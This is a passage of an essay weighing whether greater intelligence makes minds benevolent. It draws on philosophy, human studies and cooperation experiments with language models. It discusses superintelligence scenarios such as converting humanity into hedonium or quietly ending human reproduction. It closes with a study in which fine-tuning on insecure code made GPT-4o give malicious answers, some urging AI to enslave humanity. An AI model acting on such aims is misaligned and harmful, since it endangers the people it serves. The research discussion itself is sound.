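Häggström replies that the system can have all these thoughts, but what matters is which of them it has reason to accept. A more intelligent mind is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. The truth of the claim that killing all humans has negative utility depends on what "utility" means. If it means games of Go won, the claim is false when the killing doesn't change the number of wins, and an intelligent program will see this. If it means the balance of pleasure over suffering, the program can see that the claim is true, and also that its own goal has nothing to do with suffering.

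This answers the charge of arbitrariness. The program can use its goal to determine why it matters whether someone might turn it off, and what would count as a good answer. But if it considers whether Go is worth playing, that goal is its only standard, and by that standard nothing is worth more. Müller and Cannon illustrate their distinction with a soldier who only follows orders and a general who decides which battles matter. But their general gives up a battle to win the war, so she revises her instrumental goals very cleverly without ever questioning whether she should be fighting.

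The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-making AI couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that an AI that switched goals for that reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a final goal that moral insight could never dislodge. If the Tall Order is true, there may be no such goals.

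The best evidence that moral insight can change what an agent wants comes from human experience, since people do change their deepest aims. But Müller and Cannon note that we often reflect on a goal when it conflicts with another. A banker who retrains as a teacher has usually cared about children, or about being useful, for a long time. She is reflecting on concerns she already has, as Hume would have expected. A mind with only one final goal would have no other concern to weigh against it.

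Häggström goes further and suggests that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want, whereas a paperclip maker would know exactly. The closest human comparison he can think of is a heroin addict who robs his old mother. That comparison seems weak, because many addicts want to be free of their addiction. They have conflicting desires, and reflection can change a mind like that. Real AI systems may be more like these addicts than like a paperclip maker, in which case the result of reflection would depend on which concerns they started with.

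Another possibility, raised in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher*, is that reasoning about morality would leave an AI unable to act, because the goals it might adopt would conflict. Such an AI would harm nobody, but it would be useless to its owners, who would presumably replace it with one that had fewer scruples.

Müller and Cannon do not conclude that AI is safe, and they accept that a system with only instrumental intelligence could cause very great damage if people designed or used it badly. Even if they have found a flaw in the standard argument, designers would still have to choose good goals for any powerful system that could not reflect on those goals itself.

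### Goals that an AI has to learn

Steve Petersen thinks that having to learn its goals could make an AI ethical. In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), he agrees with Bostrom that what people care about is too complicated to write into a program, and concludes that a superintelligence would have to learn complex goals. To do that, it would have to reason about its goals as well as how to achieve them.

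A household robot told to keep a family comfortable would need to decide whether to wake a sleeping baby to change a damp sheet. No rule covers the case, so it would have to weigh one aim against another and adjust its understanding of "comfortable" until its decisions made sense together. People do something similar when they think about a moral problem. Petersen adds that there are no sharp lines between one agent's goals and another's, and that a superintelligence would see this especially clearly. Its attempt to make its own goals fit together could then expand to include everyone's goals, which would be ethical reasoning.

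Petersen is right that an AI with complicated goals can't treat them as a fixed formula. But a robot that served a tyrant would also have to weigh his wishes against one another and work out what he really meant, and doing so would make it serve him better. This weighing becomes ethics only if other people's goals count too. Petersen argues that they do because there are no sharp lines between agents, a claim much like Pearce's view that the division between self and others is a delusion. But an AI could agree that the line between its owner and his neighbours is blurred and still give the neighbours very little weight.

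The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that values and knowledge can't be separated. He begins with how animals choose what to do. An animal can spit out a bitter berry without first being poisoned, because evolution has given it a sense of taste that rejects many poisons. Its reaction is both a judgement that the berry is bad and a prediction that eating it would do harm. In Heylighen's view, all natural intelligence developed this way, with knowledge and values evolving together because both helped organisms to survive.

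He thinks any intelligence that works in the real world needs values to determine what is relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That gives 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Outside chess there are far more possibilities. A planner that tried to consider all of them would never act, which is one form of what AI researchers call the frame problem. Living things avoid it because their values focus their attention on the few possibilities that matter.

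Language models avoid it in a similar way, according to Heylighen. They learn which continuations are plausible from billions of human texts, which reflect people's values as well as their knowledge. A model asked to finish the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will very likely add something like "wrong". If asked to design an efficient paperclip factory, it will not propose people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that plausible. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such systems, and that a machine pursuing only a single goal would be overwhelmed by possibilities before it could threaten anyone.

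Heylighen makes a good case that a practical intelligence needs some values, but it doesn't follow that they have to be good. A burglar walking down a street notices open windows and absent cars, and a doctor at a road accident notices who is bleeding. Both solve the problem of relevance, but with different values. A spider's knowledge and values also evolved together, but that didn't make it benevolent toward flies.

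A single goal doesn't require an impossible search either. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades with winning as their only goal, and without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences. They use rough methods to pick out promising moves, and the strongest have learned those methods from their own games. Heylighen can fairly reply that a chessboard is a closed world and that an agent in the open world faces surprises of every kind. He lists rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds among the obstacles a paperclip maker would need to foresee. But people carry out large projects without foreseeing every obstacle, and an AI wouldn't have to foresee them all to do great harm.

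His account of language models also supports a weaker conclusion than he draws. He says that their answers to different prompts can seem to imply different, even inconsistent, values. A model trained on thousands of crime novels can continue a villain's speech as readily as a sermon. So the same knowledge seems able to serve many different values, much as Bostrom would expect. If language models usually give decent answers, that is because they learned from people and developers then rewarded answers that people approved of. This supports Kurzweil's inheritance claim more than the rationalists' claim, because the models would have taken their values from us rather than discovered them by reasoning.

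### Would a benevolent mind favour humans?

Even if moral insight did determine what a superintelligence wanted, that insight might not favour us. Chalmers notes that an AI might value human life only because it valued all conscious or intelligent life, and he thinks our chances of survival would then be "at best unclear". He distinguishes what would be good for us and those we care about from what would be good from a neutral point of view. If the value of a life depends on how intelligent and complex it is, replacing humans with superior machines could be bad for us but good overall.

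Pearce is as confident as anyone that superintelligence would be benevolent, but he says it need not be especially friendly to humans. He compares a godlike mind that favours our species to one that favours Aryans, and thinks a better mind would outgrow this prejudice. Such a mind wouldn't want to hurt us, but it would give great weight to the welfare of the animals we eat. Many philosophers would sympathise with it. In the PhilPapers survey, 48 percent thought it permissible to eat meat in ordinary circumstances, while 45 percent favoured vegetarianism or veganism. A superintelligence that closed every slaughterhouse would be overruling billions of people for the sake of animals.

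In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a much worse possibility, which Häggström uses to show that the Tall Order might not save us. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which requires producing as much pleasure as possible, whoever feels it. Human brains do this inefficiently. A superintelligence that acted on this truth would turn all the matter it could reach, including our bodies, into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram and second. We would then be safer with a machine that ignored moral insight.

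Few philosophers hold the views that lead to this outcome. In the PhilPapers results, 31 percent favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and only 13 percent thought that a person's well-being consists in the quality of their experiences. Thirty-two percent favoured deontology, and deontologists typically hold that it is wrong to kill innocent people even when the results would be better. If they are right, a moral superintelligence would leave us alive. But a mind far better at ethics than we are might reject theories that seem obvious to us, and rationalists have little reason to object, since they expect such a mind to correct our mistakes.

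Bostrom suggested a compromise. If people could choose the AI's values, they might let it turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium and keep only the Milky Way for themselves, which is about one galaxy in a hundred billion. A strict utilitarian would still have to refuse, because one galaxy of hedonium would contain vastly more pleasure than humanity does. The compromise therefore works only if people can give the AI a special concern for humans, which it would lack if it obeyed the true morality and that morality were utilitarian.

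Dung mentions the idea that humans arguably shouldn't resist extinction if it really were for the best, and Müller and Cannon doubt that "risk" would be the right word for such an extinction. Bernard Williams disagreed with this way of thinking. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, he imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us, and he thought people could reasonably side with their own kind. Most of us similarly think a parent may save her child without first asking whether that is best for the universe.

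Müller and Cannon add that there are arguments for human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they don't endorse this position. They also say extinction might happen without harming any humans. A superintelligence could give everyone now alive a long and happy life, persuade them not to have children, and leave the Earth to minds it considered better. A moral rule against harming people might permit all of this. Benevolence towards each person doesn't require valuing humanity's continuation, so those who want humanity to continue would need a superintelligence that valued that too.

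## Whether more intelligent people are more benevolent

If good reasoning makes a mind kinder, more intelligent people should on average be kinder, and societies should become kinder as people learn to reason better. Researchers have tested both predictions, but rarely by measuring kindness itself. Most have counted deaths in war, watched people play games for money or asked for moral opinions. People may cooperate in these games because they expect to profit, or say that cruelty is wrong but do nothing about it.

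### Did better reasoning reduce violence?

Kurzweil cites Pinker on the long decline in violence, which Pinker thinks better reasoning partly caused. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker also credits stronger governments, trade and the growing influence of women. His evidence about reasoning includes the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores of about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. By the standards of 1910, a typical teenager today would score about 130. The gains were largest on tests of abstract thinking, which Pinker believes helps people set aside their own point of view and consider somebody else's.

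Most critics have questioned whether violence declined, focusing on war. Wars between great powers and between rich countries have almost disappeared since 1945, and historians call this period the Long Peace. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, argued that this could be luck. They collected data on 565 conflicts from the first century to 2015, each with more than 3,000 victims. Wars with more than five million victims came 93 years apart on average. If such wars break out at random at that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is *e*^(−60/93), or about 52 percent.

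Their summary describes these results as "at variance" with the claim that violence has declined, but their discussion supports a weaker conclusion. They accept that the data are evidence neither for nor against a real change, because a sixty-year gap is too short to tell.

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset reached a similar conclusion from better records. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), he studied the wars between states since 1823, of which there were only 95, and found that a model with a constant risk of large wars fits them well. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he explained that the present peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could show a change, though he added that a model that included who fought and why might show one sooner.

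Other statisticians have found signs of a change in much the same wars. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, looked at wars of every size and found that battle deaths per war most likely fell around 1950. Mathematicians at the University of York instead found improvements in the 1830s and over the past 30 years. Experts disagree so much about whether and when war became less deadly that it is hard to attribute any change to better reasoning.

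Pinker had already answered an earlier essay of Taleb's in 2012, in *Fooled by Belligerence*. He points out that he never said large wars had become impossible, and that a war can become less likely even as the worst possible war becomes more destructive. Besides the length of the peace, he cites evidence that rich countries have cut conscription, spend a smaller share of their economies on their militaries, and no longer plan wars against one another. He adds that countries had almost stopped fighting wars to conquer territory, which is less convincing since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

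His best reply is that most of his book concerns other kinds of violence, such as murder, slavery, torture and cruelty to animals. Chance is unlikely to bring back slave auctions. Some of these changes, such as the campaigns against cruelty to animals, are also better evidence of benevolence than peace between nuclear powers that fear each other.

It is harder to show that reasoning caused these improvements. In the United States, IQ scores kept rising through the 1960s and 1970s while the murder rate roughly doubled. Pinker himself notes that wars between great powers became steadily more destructive from 1500 to 1945, when science made great progress. Better reasoning may help people see that a stranger's suffering matters, but it also helps them build better weapons. Education, wealth and policing improved over much the same period, so we can't determine from the historical record how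 much reasoning contributed.

### Cooperation that pays

Economists can test the effect of intelligence more directly by having people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does better by cheating in any single round but both players do better if they keep cooperating. In *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, Jones (2008) combined 36 such experiments conducted with students between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test. But Jones had only university averages, not the players' own scores, and universities with high averages differ from others in many ways.

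Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2018), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided this problem by testing the players themselves. They divided people into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group, and had each person play others from the same group. Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. As they gained experience, the higher-scoring group moved towards almost complete cooperation, while the other group cooperated less often.

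According to *Cooperative smarts* (2015), a blog post on an early version of the research, lower scorers used an always-cheat strategy more than half the time, while higher scorers almost never did. They mostly cooperated until their partner cheated, and then retaliated.

This could look like evidence that intelligent people are nicer, but another part of the experiment points to foresight. When Proto and colleagues made each game likely to end sooner, the difference between the groups disappeared. The payoffs they used in a later experiment help to explain why. Each player gets 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 50 and the other gets 12. Suppose that a player who cooperates at first will cheat for the rest of the game once her partner has cheated. Her expected totals depend on how long the game is likely to last:

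| | Four rounds on average | Two rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates, and so does her partner | 192 | 96 |
| She cheats a partner who then retaliates | 125 | 75 |
| She cooperates first, but her partner always cheats | 87 | 37 |
| Both always cheat | 100 | 50 |

In the longer game, she gains 67 points by cooperating if her partner is willing to cooperate, and loses 13 if he isn't, so cooperating is worth trying if she thinks the chance that he is willing is at least 16 percent. In the shorter game she would gain only 21 points, so she has to think the chance is at least 38 percent.

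The higher scorers cooperated more than the other group only when there was more to gain from it. Cheating lowers the partner's score for that round from 48 points to 12 whether the game is short or long, so if the higher scorers had cooperated out of concern for their partners, they should have stayed more cooperative in short games too.

The later experiment separated intelligence from kindness more clearly. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), the same economists also grouped people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. More agreeable groups cooperated more at first, but the difference faded, while the effect of intelligence was large and lasted. Intelligence mattered most in games where players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a later loss. The economists suggest that people with lower intelligence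 scores may know the better strategy but forget to follow it when a quick profit is available. If so, higher scorers cooperate more because they are better at sticking to a plan.

But foresight does not explain everything. Stephen Burks and colleagues (2009) had trainee truck drivers play a trust game, in which one person can send money to another, who then decides how much to return. The game ends there, so returning money earns nothing. More intelligent drivers sent more. When they received money, they returned more to people who had been generous and less to people who had not. This suggests that they cared about fairness even when it earned them nothing. But they were fair mainly to people who had treated them well, while a benevolent person would also care about someone who had nothing to offer.

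Intelligent people may also cooperate less when they know they are dealing with someone less able. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In a game where players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes, higher scorers tried to force their preferred outcome, although they gave way when the payoffs were more unequal. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that cooperation among equals will extend to the weak, because the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be far greater than the gap between two students.

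### People who reason about ethics for a living

A rationalist could say these experiments test the wrong ability, because careful thought about right and wrong might improve someone's character much more than skill at pattern puzzles would. Professional ethicists have had more practice at such thinking than almost anyone, so the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust investigated whether ethicists behave better than other professors.

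In 2009 Schwitzgebel compared library records and found that specialised modern books on ethics were about 50 percent more likely to be missing than similar books on other parts of philosophy. The borrowers were probably mostly professors and advanced students. He and Rust then surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other fields, and published the results in 2014. They asked about voting, giving to charity, keeping in touch with one's mother and several other matters, and they checked some of the answers against records. Ethicists didn't behave clearly better on any of them. The largest gap between opinion and conduct concerned meat:

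| | Thought it bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly | Had eaten it at their last evening meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ethicists | 60% | 37% |
| Other philosophers | 45% | 33% |
| Professors in other fields | 19% | 45% |

Studying ethics seems to have changed ethicists' opinions about eating meat more than their diets. They were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to disapprove of eating meat, but the differences in what the professors had eaten were small enough to be due to chance.

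Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner (2019) repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again behaved no better on most questions. Vegetarianism was an exception, since ethicists held stricter views on it and reported eating less meat.

These surveys can't show what studying ethics does to a person, since people who choose the subject may already differ from others. Perhaps some of them would have behaved worse without it. Schwitzgebel has suggested another explanation, that most people aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist who discovers that morality demands more than she thought may conclude that everyone falls short, and carry on as before. If he is right, sound and sincere moral reasoning can have very little effect on how people behave.

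### A class on eating meat

To test whether moral argument changes behaviour, researchers have to give it to some people and not to others. Schwitzgebel (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* and found only two studies of honesty in laboratories and two of donations to student charities. Together they suggested that ethics teaching had no overall effect, but there was too little evidence for a firm conclusion.

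He later ran a much better test with Bradford Cokelet and Singer, who has defended vegetarianism for decades. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), they assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article, with the option of watching a video, and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes. They also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what the students said they ate.

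Before the class, 52 percent of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell by about a seventh, to 45 percent, among students who had studied meat and stayed the same among those who had studied charity. Opinions changed too, with 43 percent of the meat group agreeing that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the charity group. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, the researchers saw no sign that students went back to their old habits during the two months of data collection.

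This is the best evidence here that moral teaching changes what people do. The students had nothing obvious to gain from sparing animals, and the researchers measured the students' actual purchases. But the class combined several things, so it is unclear whether the argument made the difference. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected classmates and teaching assistants had the most influence, perhaps by showing that being a vegetarian was normal and possible. He thought the video came next, and rational argument last. His co-authors thought reason played a larger role.

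Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer tested the video's effect in a second trial, reported in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*. All 730 students read and discussed an article by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched footage from factory farms. The share who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical rose from 37 to 54 percent, whether or not they saw the footage. Receipts from 113 of the students again showed that they bought less meat afterwards. The footage therefore seems unnecessary for changing students' minds, which makes argument a more plausible cause. But everyone took part in the discussions, so the trial could not separate the effect of the argument from the influence of other students.

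Andrew Jalil and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020 with a lecture on how meat affects the climate and people's health. In a follow-up published in 2023, the students were still buying less meat three years after the lecture. That is impressive for a single lecture, but some of them may have done so for their own health.

Even if argument persuaded the students, it may have worked by appealing to feelings they already had. Rachels starts from the premise that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, then describes the pain that factory farms cause and argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify it. Almost every student would have accepted the premise before the class. The argument applied a concern they already had to eating meat, which is the kind of work Hume thought reason could do. The trials don't show that the same argument would move someone who didn't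 mind causing pain.

### Generosity and psychopathy

The few studies that compare intelligence with something close to benevolence find weak links at best. Armin Falk and colleagues (2018) asked 80,000 people in 76 countries how willing they were to give to good causes without expecting anything in return, and how much of a windfall they would donate. People who thought they were good at mathematics gave somewhat more generous answers. The questions concern kindness rather than profitable cooperation, but people rated both their own ability and their own generosity. People who like to describe themselves favourably would produce the same pattern.

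Using childhood test scores avoids part of that problem. Catharine Gale and colleagues (2007) followed 8,170 British people who had taken an IQ test at the age of ten. Those who were vegetarians at 30 had scored about five points higher than the rest. The link weakened but remained when the researchers adjusted for social class and education. Some of the vegetarians probably cared about animals, but others may have been thinking of their health, and a third of all the vegetarians said they ate fish or chicken.

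Studies of psychopathy measure the opposite of benevolence by asking about callousness, lack of guilt, manipulation and reckless behaviour. Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) combined 48 samples of people tested for intelligence and for unpleasant personality traits, including psychopathy, and found no consistent connection between intelligence and those traits. A larger review by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. With a correlation that small, a person of above-average intelligence has about a 52 percent chance of being below average in psychopathy, compared with 50 percent if there were no connection.

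Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also looked at the parts of psychopathy separately. More intelligent people were slightly less cold towards others, but scored slightly higher for charm, lying and manipulation. This fits the idea that intelligence makes people better at whatever they are already inclined to do. Prison samples may mislead, because the most intelligent psychopaths may be good at avoiding arrest.

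Psychopaths could also show whether someone can know what is right and not care. James Blair (1995) tested whether psychopathic offenders could tell moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people say that hitting would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, but that talking would not. Blair's psychopaths tended to say that both would still be wrong, which suggests that they didn't fully understand morality. But they may have exaggerated their disapproval to impress him. To avoid this problem, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) gave prisoners a list of acts and told them how many of these most people would consider wrong even without a rule against them. Psychopathic prisoners picked out those acts about as well as the other prisoners did.

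Many psychopaths therefore probably know what other people consider wrong, though an internalist can still deny that they make moral judgements of their own.

### Enhancing intelligence without enhancing morals

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think it would be dangerous to make people more intelligent without also making them more moral. They made this argument in a 2008 article and developed it in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). The argument starts from the claim that harming is easier than helping. Almost any adult with a car could kill several people in a minute, but very few ever have the chance to save that many. A living body or a city works only if its parts are arranged correctly, so there are many more ways to wreck it than to improve it.

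As knowledge grows, smaller groups can do more damage. If one person in a million would use a weapon capable of ending civilisation, and a thousand people can make one, the chance that at least one of them would use it is about 0.1 percent. With a million people it is 63 percent, and with ten million it is almost certain. Cognitive enhancement could quickly increase the number of people who can make such a weapon. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people urgently need to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, with drugs or genetic changes if safe ones can be found.

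John Harris, a bioethicist, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that better reasoning is the most important moral enhancement. His example is racism, which usually involves false beliefs about other people. He thinks the best remedy for false beliefs is education and rational thought. He also worries that a treatment that made people unable to do wrong would take away their freedom, and with it much of what makes good conduct admirable.

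Some evidence supports Harris. Ian Deary and colleagues (2008) found that British children who scored higher on intelligence tests at age ten were less racist at 30 and more supportive of women who work. But the researchers measured opinions, and Schwitzgebel and Rust's research on ethicists shows how far opinions can differ from conduct. Persson and Savulescu reply that many people already know they should do more about climate change and global poverty but lack the motivation, which more reasoning will not necessarily supply.

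The disagreement depends partly on whether one looks at the average person or the worst. Harris may be right that intelligence would make most people a little better. But if it halved the share who would use the weapon, to one in two million, and ten million people could make it, the chance that somebody would use it would still be over 99 percent. Harris's best answer is that more intelligent people would also be better at catching the culprits and defending against their weapons, which the calculation leaves out. That would make the world safer without making the culprits more benevolent.

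### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to expect intelligence to bring goodness. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested this in nine studies with a total of 3,895 participants. In some of them, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and then learned that a breakthrough had suddenly made the man or the AI far more intelligent. They rated both as more moral after the change, with a larger increase for the AI.

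Myers and Everett then told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. Participants still expected the more intelligent AI to know more about morality, which is reasonable, and also to be more motivated to help others and avoid harm, which doesn't follow from the definition. They didn't consistently see the more intelligent AI as less dangerous. These results are no evidence that the participants' belief is true, but they may help explain why the convergence claim appeals to people who have never heard an argument for it.

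### What all humans share

People who expect intelligent machines to be good may be generalising from the people they know. Even a much stronger link between intelligence and kindness in humans might not hold for other minds, because nearly all humans share evolved social emotions such as sympathy, guilt and anger at cheats. These emotions appear early. In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that most 18-month-olds would pick up an object that a stranger had dropped and could not reach, without reward or praise.

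The studies therefore compare people who differ in intelligence but share most of their emotions. A correlation between intelligence and benevolence among these people would not show that intelligence creates sympathy, because intelligence may instead help people who already feel sympathy to act on it more widely and effectively.

The closest human examples of a mind without sympathy are people who lost some of their capacity for emotion in infancy. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable, educated families. As they got older they lied, stole, neglected their own children and showed little guilt. They also reasoned about moral problems the way children do, whereas people who suffer similar damage as adults usually keep their knowledge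 of right and wrong.

Ordinary intelligence and a good upbringing were evidently not enough for these two patients to become kind, or even to learn how others think about morality. Two cases can't settle the matter. The damage also made the patients bad at learning from punishment and at planning their lives, so a rationalist can fairly say that they did not reason well. But a machine could be excellent at learning and planning and still lack the feelings that these patients had lost.

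## Whether more capable AI systems behave better

Language models let researchers study reasoning in minds that lack human biology, including genetically inherited sympathy. If good reasoning leads to benevolence, models that reason better should treat others better, provided nothing else about them changes. But other things nearly always change too, because developers keep adjusting how they train models to behave.

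### A game about sharing

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a public goods game in which four players started with 100 points each. Each player could keep the points or put them all into a pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the four. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so she loses 50 whatever the others do, but each of the other three gains 50. Each player ends with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does. A player who keeps her points while the others contribute ends with 250 and leaves them with 150 each.

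Li and Shirado compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Each model played 100 separate one-round games:

| Company | Ordinary model | Games in which it contributed | Reasoning model | Games in which it contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
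| DeepSeek | V3 | 23% | R1 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same model with extended thinking | 93% |

The models in a row may differ in other ways too, since a company that trains a model to reason can also change how it behaves in other ways. Li and Shirado therefore also had GPT-4o write out its reasoning before choosing. It contributed in 96 percent of games when it answered at once and in 33 percent when it first wrote fifteen steps of reasoning. Its training was the same in both cases, so the extra steps must have caused the drop.

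A player who keeps her points may simply expect everyone else to do so. The dictator game removes that excuse. One player has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner, who has none and can't respond. GPT-4o gave away 50 points on average and o1 gave 42. DeepSeek's average fell from 49 to 28 with reasoning, and Claude's from 41 to 32. The reasoning models were less generous, but a purely selfish player would have given nothing. Since o1 gave nearly as much as GPT-4o here, its refusal to contribute to the pot looks more like strategy than indifference to other players. (The points were worth nothing to any of the models, so even a large gift cost them little.)

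Li and Shirado suggest that models are generous at first because developers reward them for behaving in ways people like. They think reasoning may make models greedy because some of its techniques come from programs that play poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. A simpler explanation is that these models were trained on a lot of game theory. The textbook answer to a one-round public goods game is to keep the points, and a model that works through the problem is more likely to reach that answer.

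In repeated games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 did better than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions. Economists found the opposite with students, whose higher-scoring groups cooperated more. But the students knew roughly how long their games would last, whereas Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, which gave the models less reason to plan ahead.

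*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game, in which seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens per round for fifteen rounds. The copies could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model from Meta, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than people had in a similar experiment. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4.

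One pattern in the same results goes against the paper's title. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested another reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of effort, and it contributed 9.3 tokens at low effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. They ran the high setting only once, so this is weak evidence, but more reasoning did not reduce this model's contributions.

Llama's explanations also make it hard to call its contributions kind. In one round, its stated reason for contributing everything was to raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". A model's explanation may not describe what produced its choice, but even if we set the explanation aside, a generous contribution in this game doesn't prove benevolence.

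### What newer models do

Later experiments suggest that reasoning alone does not explain the difference. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In one-round games, all the recent models cheated nearly every time, whether they reasoned or not. Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated.

However, Tewolde and colleagues had told every model to maximise its own points. A model that cheated may have been selfish or may have been following that instruction, and it might have behaved more generously without it.

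The same models cooperated much more when cooperating served their own interests. Without added incentives, they achieved about 7 percent of the possible gain from cooperation. This rose to 59 percent when the game went on for an unknown number of rounds, and to 80 percent when players could sign contracts that rewarded cooperation. Similarly, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated in a game where cooperating is each player's best move, while older models without reasoning sometimes failed to.

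Even cooperation in a single round can come from calculation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models how similar their partner was to them. Some models switched from cheating to full cooperation when the similarity score reached 60 to 80 percent. This can make sense under the payoffs in *CoopEval*, where each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Let *s* be the chance that a partner makes the same choice as you. You can expect 2*s* points if you cooperate and *s* + 3(1 − *s*) if you cheat, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 75 percent. An agent can reason this way without caring about its partner, and it would have no reason to cooperate with someone who thought very differently, such as a person.

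In the widest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. The models differed little in how well they competed and coordinated, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

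The changes from older to newer models also went in both directions. OpenAI's small models fell from 50 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so greater capability alone can't explain both changes.

Affonso found that Anthropic's larger models cooperated much more than its smaller ones. This might favour the rationalists, but some of the difference may come from the models' opponents. The larger models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the smaller ones also played other language models.

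The last round of a game of known length is the most revealing, because nobody can reward or punish a player afterwards. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the tenth. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, though he admits that it may just not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game. But Claude cooperated only 4.5 percent of the time after its partner had cheated, much as the truck drivers in the trust game were fair mainly to those who had been fair to them.

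Other abilities, such as memory, can also affect cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that cooperation by Meta's Llama 4 Scout in a public goods game fell from 100 percent when it could see no past rounds to about 70 percent when it could see eighty. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated almost every time, regardless of how many past rounds it could see.

### Changing a model's aims

Bostrom's thesis implies that two minds could have the same abilities and very different aims. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an unexpected way to produce something like this. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics or people. But when asked unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, the new model often gave malicious answers, some of which recommended that AI enslave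 humanity. On a small set of chosen questions, it gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

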